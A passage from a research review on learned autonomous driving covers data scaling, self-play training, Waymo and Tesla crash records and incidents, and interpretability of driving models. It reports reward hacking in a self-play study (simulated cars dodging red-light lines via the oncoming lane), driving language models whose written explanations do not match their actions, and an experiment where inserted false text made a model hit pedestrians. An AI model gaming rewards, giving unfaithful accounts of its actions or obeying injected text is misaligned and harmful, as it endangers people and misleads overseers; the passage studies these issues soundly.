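The four studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

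| Study | Input | Planner's output | What the researchers increased | Closed-loop test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | Camera images | One path | Data | Two highway routes | No gain after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Cameras and lidar | Several scored paths, learned by regression | Data | 100 reconstructed scenes | Safety gains slowed |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Object positions and map | Many sampled paths | Computation, including model size and data | Simulated traffic scenes | Failures kept falling |
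| Holtz and colleagues | Camera images | One path, sampled by diffusion | Data | 220 CARLA routes | Success kept rising |

The difference between real and rendered images may explain some of the disagreement. NVIDIA's models trained on real photographs but were tested on rendered images. Waymo's models never received images, and BevAD trained and tested in the same simulator, so neither faced that change. Altering the training images did not raise the plateau in NVIDIA's results, but it may not have eliminated the difference between real and rendered images either.

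Test length matters too. A car at 120 km/h covers 1 km in 30 seconds, so a model that leaves the road after about 1 km might get through many of Waymo's scenes without failing.

Waymo enlarged the model along with the data, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of more data. Model size probably doesn't fully explain NVIDIA's plateau, though, because the closed-loop distance levelled off with both image encoders.

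Of the differences between the studies, the planner has the best evidence behind it, since Holtz and colleagues varied it while keeping the rest of the system the same. Both studies with continuing gains used planners that sample from a range of possible paths. But in *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) found that single-path planners also improved steadily when the added data was of a different kind. They moved the car off its recorded path in simulation, generated a suitable response and the matching camera views, and trained on these together with the real recordings. The plateau is therefore not a general limit of learning from data, and seems to arise when a planner that has not learned to recover or to choose between alternatives is trained on more of the same recordings.

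### Collecting rare cases on purpose

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a few well-chosen examples could help the model more than a large general increase in data. They sorted their recordings into 23 types of situation and picked two in which the model did badly. They then included more examples of these two types while keeping the total at 2 million.

| Situation | Examples before | Examples after | Error before | Error after |
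|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 | 21,836 | 0.788 | 0.529 |
| Side road to main road | 643 | 2,569 | 0.786 | 0.593 |

The error fell by a third in the first case and by a quarter in the second, which took fewer than 2,000 extra examples. Under the power law for the whole dataset, cutting the error by a quarter would take four to five times as much data overall.

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed two types of situation from the training data: steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model's error was clearly larger in these situations than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, and on the highway the model did better than in the familiar situations. They conclude that it had combined two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and steering around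 obstacles at low speed. The result counts against a strong version of the Shanghai group's claim that data-driven systems lack this ability. However, both experiments were open-loop, and the model combined two manoeuvres it already knew, not two ideas like "loose" and "cargo".

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, automated the choice of data. Their method, MOSAIC, divides a pool of clips into groups, for example by city, and uses small training runs to estimate how much the driving score would rise after adding *n* clips from each group:

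gain = *a*(1 − e^(−*n*/τ))

Here *a* is the most the group can add, and τ controls how quickly the gain from each additional clip shrinks. Suppose Boston has *a* = 4 and τ = 500, and Las Vegas has *a* = 6 and τ = 3,000. The first Boston clip adds about 4/500, or 0.008 points, and the first Las Vegas clip adds about 6/3,000, or 0.002. MOSAIC therefore takes about 690 Boston clips, until the next one would also add only 0.002 points, and then starts to mix in Las Vegas clips.

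On NAVSIM's newer driving score, MOSAIC matched the results of training on the full pool while using 42% fewer clips. It reduces the data needed for common and fairly rare situations, but because it only selects from recorded clips, it cannot add a hazard that is missing from the pool.

### Practice without a teacher

Self-play does not need recorded driving at all. It is a form of reinforcement learning in which a network practises among copies of itself, as the best-known Go programs did. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applied it to driving at Apple, using a simulator called Gigaflow. Training repeats four steps:

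1. Place up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, each with a destination.
2. Let one shared network choose every road user's next action from the lanes, signals and traffic around it.
3. Reward each one for reaching its destination, and penalise it for collisions, poor lane position, harsh movements, and running red lights or stop signs.
4. Adjust the network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely.

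The reward weights vary randomly between road users. Most obey the signals, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No road user has access to the others' weights, so the network has to learn to handle unpredictable neighbours.

Gigaflow also addresses the uneventful driving that dominates recorded data. A second network predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. On an empty road, the prediction is usually right and there is little to learn. The researchers discarded such samples, up to 80% of the total, which concentrated training on moments when an action had made things clearly better or worse.

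A full run simulated 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-GPU computer. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost under $8,000. In a test where blocked lanes forced several streams of cars into one, the cars all merged reliably only after tens of millions of kilometres of practice.

The network, trained without any human driving data, beat the best specialised systems on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided five. Driving among careful copies of itself, it covered over 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the figures are not comparable because real drivers share the road with people who are tired, drunk or in a hurry.

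Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, had much less success with a similar approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, with between 57 and 630 years of experience. Their driving scores on three sets of CARLA routes were between 17 and 30, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Gigaflow had an advantage because it had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps.

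Their better network was about as good as Gigaflow at avoiding collisions, and most of the points it lost were for breaking traffic rules. The simulator drew each red light as a line across the entry lane and penalised cars for crossing it, so some cars drove around it in the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. It accounted for 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. The network also had no reward for halting at stop signs, and it usually stopped only when it had to give way. People still have to define good driving for self-play, even though it doesn't need human examples.

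Human conventions are harder to write down. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that self-play has mostly succeeded in zero-sum games, where a strong strategy works against any opponent. On a narrow road, by contrast, two cars can pass safely if both move left or both move right, so copies of one network may settle on a convention that no human driver expects. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such conventions "effective but alien" and add a small amount of human driving data to counter them. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the network for behaving as a model of human drivers predicts.

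### Learning Singapore from a map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* uses a similar anchor to move a driving policy between cities. Its method, NOMAD, starts with a policy cloned from human driving in Boston and lets it practise on a map of Singapore. The researchers placed simulated cars at random on the Singapore lanes, using rough figures for traffic density and speed, and gave each car a destination. The reward has three parts:

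- +1 for reaching the destination
- −0.75 for a collision
- −0.75 for leaving the road

It does not mention lanes, traffic lights or comfort. A car that briefly hits another and then reaches its destination can still come out ahead, with 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. To keep such a crude reward from producing strange driving, NOMAD subtracts a penalty for departing from the Boston policy. In each situation, the penalty is 0.08 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence

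Σ π⁰(*a*) log(π⁰(*a*) / π(*a*))

where π⁰(*a*) is the probability that the Boston policy gives to action *a*, and π(*a*) is the new policy's probability. Suppose the Boston policy slows down with probability 0.8 and keeps its speed with probability 0.2. If the new policy makes both equally likely, the divergence is 0.19. If it almost never slows down, with a probability of 0.01, the divergence is 3.19. The new policy can thus shift its preferences cheaply, but it pays heavily for abandoning something the Boston drivers usually did. It will do so only if the reward in Singapore makes up for the cost.

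The table shows results for scenes recorded in Singapore. Realism measures how closely the movements resemble those of human drivers. NOMAD's figures are ranges because the researchers kept several versions, some more successful and others more realistic.

| Policy | Reached destination | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston policy, unchanged | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Behaviour cloning on 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55.5% | 0.701 |
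| NOMAD | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human drives, converted to the policy's actions | 88.3% | 0.806 |

Most of the gain came from staying on the road. Failures involving leaving the road fell from 36.0% of cases to 0.9%, while those involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Both the map and the penalty mattered. The same amount of practice on Boston streets helped much less in Singapore. A policy trained from scratch by practice in Singapore, with no Boston policy to start from or return to, succeeded nearly every time but drove less like a human. Adding human recordings from Singapore improved on NOMAD only modestly. A map and practice can therefore replace most of the local data needed to handle differences in road layout.

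The test was lenient in several ways. Scenes lasted nine seconds and typically started with three vehicles. In the main results, NOMAD controlled every moving vehicle, so it did not have to deal with Singapore's drivers. A car that hit something could still count as successful if it reached its destination. The traffic figures came from recordings of Singapore, although a city's traffic sensors could supply them.

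NOMAD and Gigaflow receive the positions of nearby objects directly, but *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any sensors on a real car can supply this information. *Pictura* instead draws the lanes and boxes as they would appear from the driver's seat. This rendering omits realistic surfaces and is fast enough for self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains from images, using a version of DAgger with many cars at once.

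Better images would not add hazards that the simulator leaves out. Gigaflow represents every fixed obstacle as a parked vehicle, so a network can practise there for 9,500 years without encountering a lorry that sheds its load. Before a network could learn to handle this hazard through self-play, an engineer would have to think of it and program how the load falls.

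## What do robotaxis and driver-assistance systems show on public roads?

Public streets contain hazards that no simulator designer anticipated, and Waymo's robotaxis have now driven on them enough to be compared with human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They crash far less often than people do, which is a better record than the CARLA results alone would suggest. However, Waymo selects where they drive, and they have failed in some uncommon situations.

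### Waymo's crash record

The miles come from five areas. The rates below count every crash in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
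| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over this distance, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 at the benchmark rate. About three of the Waymo crashes killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. The difference varies by type of crash.

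| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes are front-to-rear. These include cases where another driver hits a robotaxi from behind, which even a careful driver in front can do little to prevent.

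Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, requires from operators of driverless cars. For the human benchmark, its researchers use police records and mileage from the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, down from 82%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, describes the method and applies it to the first 56.7 million miles.

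The benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or in old cars without modern safety features. Sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be harder to beat, but nobody has the mileage figures to calculate their crash rate. The comparison also does not account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo relies on police reports for serious injuries and marks a case as unknown if the report does not arrive in time, so its count may be slightly too low. However, it does not correct the human figures for unreported serious crashes.

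The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers removed duplicate records from the federal data and judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

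The two comparisons agree less on individual cities. IIHS found a rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures may be right, since they cover different years and different kinds of crash. But Waymo's figure depends heavily on the city's human benchmark, which is 2.7 times as high as the one in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own cars had fairly similar rates in the two cities.

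### Driving somewhere new

Waymo's injury rate differs little between the five areas, and it is no worse in Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo has driven the fewest miles. This counts against the strongest version of the Shanghai group's criticism, that systems trained on data cannot cope with the variety of real roads. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cities. Waymo's charts leave out any city with too few miles for a statistical comparison, so they don't show how the cars perform in their first weeks in a new place. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo also prepares maps, and in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how the company chooses which roads within an area to map.

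Tesla and the British company Wayve aim to drive without detailed local maps, which would make their records a more direct test of generalisation. However, IIHS points out that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for the others. Most of Tesla's experience also comes from customers' cars, in which a person has to supervise the system. When that person brakes in time, the system's mistake does not appear in the crash statistics.

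Tesla has begun to remove human supervisors from its robotaxis. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the company started commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to check whether the vehicle meets federal equipment standards, but the audit will not establish how well it drives.

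### A death in Tempe

The best-known failure of an automated car, and one of the earliest, happened on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a list kept by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), includes the crash. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate carmakers.

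The board found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and after each switch it ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two employees in each car.

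The gap came from an assumption that engineers had built into the software, and more recordings of pedestrians would not have closed the gap unless someone had also removed the assumption. The case therefore supports the argument for common sense less than it seems to, even though any human driver knows that people cross roads wherever they like.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened the investigation. Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

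1. Engineers had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, they changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The car then moved off to clear the way, and passed the flashing lights and the stop arm.

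The feature in the first step had caused no such trouble before the predictions changed, so Waymo traced the fault to the way two parts of its software interacted rather than to a shortage of school buses in its data. The cars were already stopping for the bus, so missing knowledge was not the cause either. They also had a sensible rule against obstructing a bus, and followed it when the rule to stop should have taken priority. A driving system with more written knowledge would have more rules that could conflict in this way.

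Waymo changed the software so that remaining stopped for a school bus takes priority, and installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different kind of failure in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five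 other vehicles passed the same bus. The board has not yet determined a probable cause, but its account shows that the car behaved correctly until a person gave it wrong information.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, had already concluded that the recall did not fully solve the problem. He expects the board's final report to take one to two years. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall update was adequate for 2,895 vehicles, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports totals of 19 violations in Austin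 and six in Atlanta.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. Twenty-five violations are also few relative to the distance Waymo's cars drive, which was about two million miles a week in late 2025. None of the violations led to a reported collision, so crash rates barely reflect a fault that put children at risk.

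### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. At least three obstructed the emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

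Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car could also send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road. IoT Insider reports that Waymo traced the delays to procedures it had designed in its early days, when it had fewer cars.

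Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo promised an update that would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and new training for first responders. The update means fewer checks by people, so its safety depends on how well the software judges a dark junction by itself. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. The update may not solve this problem, which is hard to untangle if each car and its remote assistant deal with that car alone.

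Waymo and San Francisco describe the harm from stalled robotaxis differently. A Waymo representative told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the regulator about three events that affected the fire department, but acknowledged that its records could not give a complete picture.

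A power cut is a long-tail event, but unlike an ostrich on the road, which confuses one car, it presents hundreds of cars with the same difficulty in the same hour. Remote assistance that works well for scattered problems can then be overwhelmed. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

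### Gates, chains and closed ramps

Two other Waymo recalls resemble the failures in CARLA more closely. Before an update in November 2024, some cars ran into chains, gates and similar barriers, though nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barriers or responded to them, so the fault could lie in perception or planning. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

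The Fail2Drive models did worst in scenes such as blocked roads and unusual roadworks. This similarity makes it plausible that Waymo's cars share some of the same weakness, though far more mildly, given their crash record. It does not establish that they had learned a misleading cue, as PlanT 2.0 had, because a wrong map or a badly chosen threshold could produce the same behaviour.

### Investigations of Tesla

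NHTSA's main investigation of Tesla covers 2.88 million cars with its "Full Self-Driving" system (FSD), which steers, changes lanes and follows a route under a driver's supervision. The regulator opened it in October 2025 with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by Sina Auto. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Other reports described lane changes into oncoming traffic. The regulator also planned to examine how the system behaves at railway crossings. A separate investigation, opened in 2024, concerns four crashes in poor visibility and covers about 2.4 million cars.

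Two more recent sources offer weaker evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The petition rests on three videos, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in federal records of crashes where Tesla had reported that one of its two driver-assistance systems was on. The records are heavily redacted, and a system can be on during a crash without having caused it.

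In simulation, models that copy an expert also commonly run red lights, which researchers have attributed to causal confusion. The regulator has described this behaviour in Teslas but has not published a cause. Some owners complained that FSD failed to detect the state of the traffic lights, which would be a perception error. IIHS notes that the monotony of supervising such a system wears down drivers' attention and that many trust it too much, so each of these crashes involved a failure by the software and another by the person meant to correct it.

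### Who or what deserves the credit?

Waymo's system combines maps, remote staff, software that detects objects, a predictor of what other road users will do, and deliberately designed behaviour such as giving way to priority vehicles. In late 2025, the company also described a learned model with a vision-language component, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, and separate software in the car that checks planned paths. Before releasing a new version, the company assesses whether it is safe enough to drive without a person on board.

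Other companies rely on learned models, sensors, maps and rules to different degrees. Tesla and Wayve use an end-to-end model for most of the driving, and Tesla uses cameras without lidar. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, combines learned perception with maps built from data from its customers' cars and a formal set of safety rules that limit what the planner may do.

The low crash rate of Waymo's cars could therefore come from their learned models, which improve with more data and computation in the company's own simulations. It could also come from lidar that works in the dark, mapped streets, a check that rejects dangerous paths, or the cars' ability to stop and request help. The choice of cities and roads also plays a part. The whole 82% reduction in injury crashes cannot be credited to data-driven learning, or to the language model added as a knowledge-driven component, since Waymo's results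 were already good in the years that IIHS studied, before the company described that component.

The failures are just as hard to attribute to either approach. In the school-bus case, a new predictor triggered an older feature, and two months after the repair a remote worker's mistake led to the same violation. In the power cut, a sound rule depended on a support team that was too small for the emergency. Critics who cite these incidents as evidence against learning from data would have to show that a learned component caused them, and the official explanations do not establish that.

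Researchers can separate such influences in a simulator, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did by moving one traffic cone at a time. To do this on the road, Waymo would have to run the same cars on the same streets with the maps, the designed rules or the remote staff removed, which would be hard to justify given the safety risk, for example near school buses.

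## Can anyone tell why a learned driver acted as it did?

Waymo could trace its school-bus fault to two separate parts of its software, but an end-to-end model offers engineers fewer places to look.

People who ask why a car acted as it did may want different things. A passenger or a court wants an explanation of one decision. An engineer wants the cause of a fault, so that the repair also works in other scenes. A company about to release a car wants to predict where it will fail. If a car stops and displays "pedestrian ahead", that may satisfy the passenger. But if the network stopped only because the car in front did, an engineer who trusts the display will repair the wrong thing, and the company will not expect the car to hit a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road.

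### Looking inside the network

A saliency map colours each part of a camera image by how much a small change there would alter the network's output. An attention map shows the weights a network calculates to combine pieces of its input. Both are quick to produce for a single decision and can give an engineer something to check, such as a bright patch on a billboard. But a bright patch on a traffic light doesn't show whether the network used the light's colour or only treated the light as a sign of a junction.

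A model can also give high attention to content that hardly affects its output. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained language models to write out their reasoning and then a path. While one model produced its path, 19% of the attention in its final layer went to the reasoning. Yet when the researchers inserted a contradictory decision into the reasoning of a closely related model, its driving score barely changed.

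Readable intermediate outputs, such as a list of detected objects, help separate perception errors from planning errors. In a modular system, such a list can be a complete record of the planner's inputs, but an end-to-end planner may use features that never appear in it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) points out that neither these outputs nor written reasoning identifies the internal features that the planner uses to choose a path.

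To find such features, researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a fact from the network's activations (the numbers its layers produce). If a probe can predict where a nearby car will be in two seconds, the activations contain that information, but the planner may not use it. To establish a cause, researchers have to change an input or an internal feature and check whether the path changes, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did when they removed the traffic cones.

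Single neurons are a poor target for such changes because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It approximates a list of *d* activations, *x*, as

*x* ≈ *Dz*

where *D* is a learned dictionary of *m* directions, with *m* larger than *d*, and *z* is a list of *m* weights that are mostly zero. Each scene then activates only a few directions, and ideally each direction stands for one concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* applies this to an end-to-end model, to test whether the directions match the car's motion or things in view and whether changing them alters the driving.

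### What planners predict before a crash

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used both probes and interventions to study a behaviour-cloned policy, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, an imitation-learned model that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. All three worked from recorded positions in Waymo's public dataset instead of camera images. The researchers left out scenes with traffic lights because their simulator could not handle the lights.

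The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid of 12.5-metre cells and trained the probes to predict which cell a vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. Because some of this can be predicted from the raw input alone, they trained a second set of probes on that input and counted only the first set's improvement over the second.

For the behaviour-cloned policy, this improvement grew until the training set reached about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off, while its driving improved little after about 20,000. The reinforcement-learning policy also drove better with more data, but the probes' advantage in predicting other vehicles shrank, and its activations came to emphasise its own plan. Better driving therefore did not always come with better internal predictions of other vehicles.

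More data also helped both policies disregard distant vehicles, but their activations were not clearly stronger for nearby vehicles that were approaching than for those moving away. In simulated drives that ended in a collision, the behaviour-cloned policy's signal for the area close to the car was weak and diffuse until the last second, which Jeon and colleagues consider too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely for a firm result.

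This evidence is correlational. A late signal and a crash can have a common cause, such as another driver who swerves without warning.

Another experiment tested what caused the policies' behavior by removing all the other vehicles from the scenes. Both policies left the road more often and made less progress, although an empty road should be easier. They had evidently come to rely on other vehicles for something besides avoiding them. The decline was smaller for policies trained on more data.

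In the other experiment, they changed the network's internal description of one nearby vehicle, *g*, to

*g*′ = *g* + α*w*

Here *w* is the direction that the probes associate with the vehicle being in a chosen cell, averaged over the four time horizons, and α sets the strength of the change. The input stays the same, but the network continues as if it had predicted a different position for that vehicle. The researchers either moved the vehicle's predicted position into the car's path or corrected a mistaken prediction. They then used another probe to read the car's own plan from a later layer. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the behaviour-cloned policy, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 40 of 64 for SMART.

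This is causal evidence that predictions about other vehicles affect the plan, at least in about 60% of cases. But the effect on the plan was measured with a probe, and the car did not drive the altered path. Only 34 cases involved correcting a mistake. The study suggests that predictions that come too late are a fault worth fixing, but it does not establish that a company could use the probes to forecast which scenes will end in a crash.

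### Plausible or faithful?

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) seem to make all this unnecessary. They produce both text and a driving path, and many write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before the path.

An explanation is plausible if a person finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the action. A language model trained on explanations can write plausible ones whether or not they are faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, add that reasoning can be functional, meaning it improves the driving, without being faithful. For example, learning to write about pedestrians might help a network detect them, even if the path it plans never depends on what it writes.

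Song and colleagues looked for this dependence in models they trained on 50,000 scenes from nuPlan. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each scene, using exact object positions and the path the human driver took. The models also received the car's speed, past movement and route as text. The table shows the models' scores out of 100 for three-second plans.

| Model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
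|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning, then a path | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Writes only a path | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Writes only a path, no cameras | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Writes reasoning, no speed, past movement or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| First model, with a contradictory decision inserted | 92.4 | 92.2 |

Training the model to write out its reasoning did not improve its score, and replacing the decision in that reasoning with a contradictory one from another scene barely lowered the score. But this replaced only the last part of the text, so the model could still have used its own description of the scene. A path can also change without affecting the score.

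In another test, whose result is harder to explain away, the researchers reversed the sideways part of the car's past movement, so that a leftward movement appeared to be rightward. The planned path also switched sides, but in every output they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons, based on the images, for going in the original direction. A crash investigator reading that text would get a sensible account of a manoeuvre the car did not make.

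### Rewarding agreement

NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo-R1 model to avoid such contradictions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that supervised training teaches a model to imitate both the text and the path but includes no explicit check that they match. A later stage of reinforcement learning therefore adds three rewards:

- **Reasoning quality.** A separate language model compares the text with a reference explanation and gives it a grade from 0 to 5.
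- **Consistency.** Software converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise.
- **Path quality.** The model loses reward for collisions, jerky movement and distance from the expert's path.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that consistency rose by 37% and the average reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5. However, the consistency reward is the same whether the text determines the path or happens to match it.

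In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found that a model's text and its planned driving can differ widely. (This Nguyen is not the one who led the work on LEAD.) They tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in CARLA, first measuring how often the text agreed with the planned change of speed. ORION did best, with the two agreeing at least 74% of the time in every type of scene. For the newer Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because it kept calling for braking after the car had already slowed to a crawl.

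They then took a passage that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty street.

| Text inserted into ORION | Steps where the planned path became shorter | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The original passage | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's path depended on the text but not on its meaning. The two had agreed so often because both responded to the same images.

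Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of text. On the empty street, false text about a pedestrian or a car shortened its planned path, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it. With the false text about a car, it had travelled 20 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds.

Text with this much influence can also cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle in a road in the CARLA simulator and inserted text saying the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. Without the false text, it stopped every time. The model was trained on real streets, so CARLA's unfamiliar graphics may have made it rely on the text more than it would on a real road.

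The researchers describe this as a trade-off. Text that controls the path explains it better, but errors in the text become driving errors. ORION got the colour of a nearby red light right in only 54% of the cases where it mentioned one, so it may be fortunate that its path did not depend on what the text meant.

### Editing the text and the scene

An edit can change the path just because the wording is different. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by measuring how far an edit moved the path in each scene and subtracting how far a paraphrase moved it. For comparison, they also measured the effect of blanking the cameras. The table gives the average movement of the path in metres.

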